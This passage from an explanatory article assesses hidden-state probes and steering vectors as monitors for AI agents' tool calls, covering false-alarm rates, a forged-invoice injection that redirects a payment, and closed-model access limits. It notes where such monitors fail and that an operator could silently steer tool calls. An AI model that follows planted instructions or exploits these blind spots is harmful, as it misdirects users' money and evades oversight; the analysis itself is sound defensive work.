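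$$\text{FPR} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\big)$$

Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of cases below it, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and 100 of them are wrong. The first three rows below use the formula, and the last two use false-alarm rates that Yeats and colleagues measured in the later layers of their models:

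| Alarm | Wrong calls caught | Correct calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.7, high threshold | 18 | about 500 |
| AUROC 0.7, medium threshold | 50 | about 2,270 |
| AUROC 0.7, low threshold | 90 | about 6,980 |
| Probes on 70-billion-parameter models | 90 | about 3,370 |
| Probes on 8-billion-parameter models | 90 | about 4,950 to 5,940 |

At the medium threshold, only about one alarm in 46 flags a call that is actually wrong. To catch 90 of the 100 wrong calls, the alarm has to flag about 70% of all calls, which is little better than checking everything. Even the probes on the largest models would raise about 37 false alarms for each error they caught. Errors were much more common in Yeats and colleagues' tests. If one call in ten were wrong, about 23% of the alarms from the largest models' probes would be correct.

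No approver would keep reading requests at the rates in the table. The alarm is better used to choose which calls get another automatic check. At the medium threshold, the harness could send about 23% of calls to a second model and catch at most half of the errors, whereas a random 23% of calls would contain only about 23% of them. A low warning score shouldn't count as approval, because the alarm would miss half of the wrong calls at this threshold.

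Fast checks don't need this kind of selection. The harness can compare every account number with the supplier record, regardless of the probe's score.

### The same tool with a different account

Tool vectors can't help with the forged invoice, because the agent calls `pay` whether the money is going to account 4471 or 9026. Wu and colleagues tried and failed to control an argument's value by steering. When steering changed the tool, some models adjusted the arguments to fit. For example, a weather request for "Tokyo" became a search for "weather in Tokyo". But the models made similar adjustments when the researchers just supplied the new tool's name, so the steering vector may not have contributed to the arguments.

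The probes from Yeats and colleagues cover wrong values, but only those the model produced by mistake on clean requests. If an agent copies 9026 correctly from a forged PDF, its hidden state may look much like that of an agent copying a genuine number. Training a probe for this case would require runs in which agents followed hidden instructions and runs in which a similar document contained none. Even then, the probe might learn to recognize the style of the attacks in its training set. If the forged PDF contained only a false account number and no instruction, the hidden state might contain no sign of the attack for the probe to detect.

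Wu and colleagues also tested their method on twenty multi-turn airline tasks, replacing the model's own choice of tool with the one the tool vectors predicted. The change in the share of tasks completed ranged from −30 to +5 percentage points, depending on the model. For the models they tested, the prediction was therefore not reliable enough to override the agent's choice, though it might still justify checking that choice.

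### Who can read the hidden states

All of these methods need access to numbers inside the model, which a company can record if it runs an open model on its own computers. The extra computation takes under a tenth of a millisecond per request for the gap between tool vectors and under a millisecond for Sun and colleagues' probe. However, the software that runs the model may not give access to every layer. Yeats and colleagues generated calls with vLLM, a fast program for running models, but at the time it gave access only to the last layer, so they had to feed each finished call through a slower program to record the others. A gate that worked this way would delay every call.

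A customer who uses a closed model through an API receives its output but not its hidden states. Choo and colleagues state that their method can't work there. If the provider returns token probabilities, the customer could use the difference in probability between the most likely first tokens, but that was the weaker signal in most of Wu and colleagues' tests. Running the same conversation through an open model might reveal something about the request, but it wouldn't show what the closed model was about to do.

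The provider could run the probes itself and return a warning with each tool call. The customer would need to know what data the probe was trained on, its error rates on similar tasks, and whether the provider had retested it since the latest model update. None of the studies in this section tested a frontier model, and the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters. Probes worked better on the larger models in Yeats and colleagues' study, but that doesn't establish how well they would work on much larger ones.

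An operator with access to the hidden states can also change them. Wu and colleagues point out that an operator could redirect an important tool call without leaving any sign in the model's response. A company that rents an open model from a hosting service therefore has to trust the host not to interfere. The company's own harness can still check the tool, arguments and permission for each call, because these checks don't depend on how the model chose the call.
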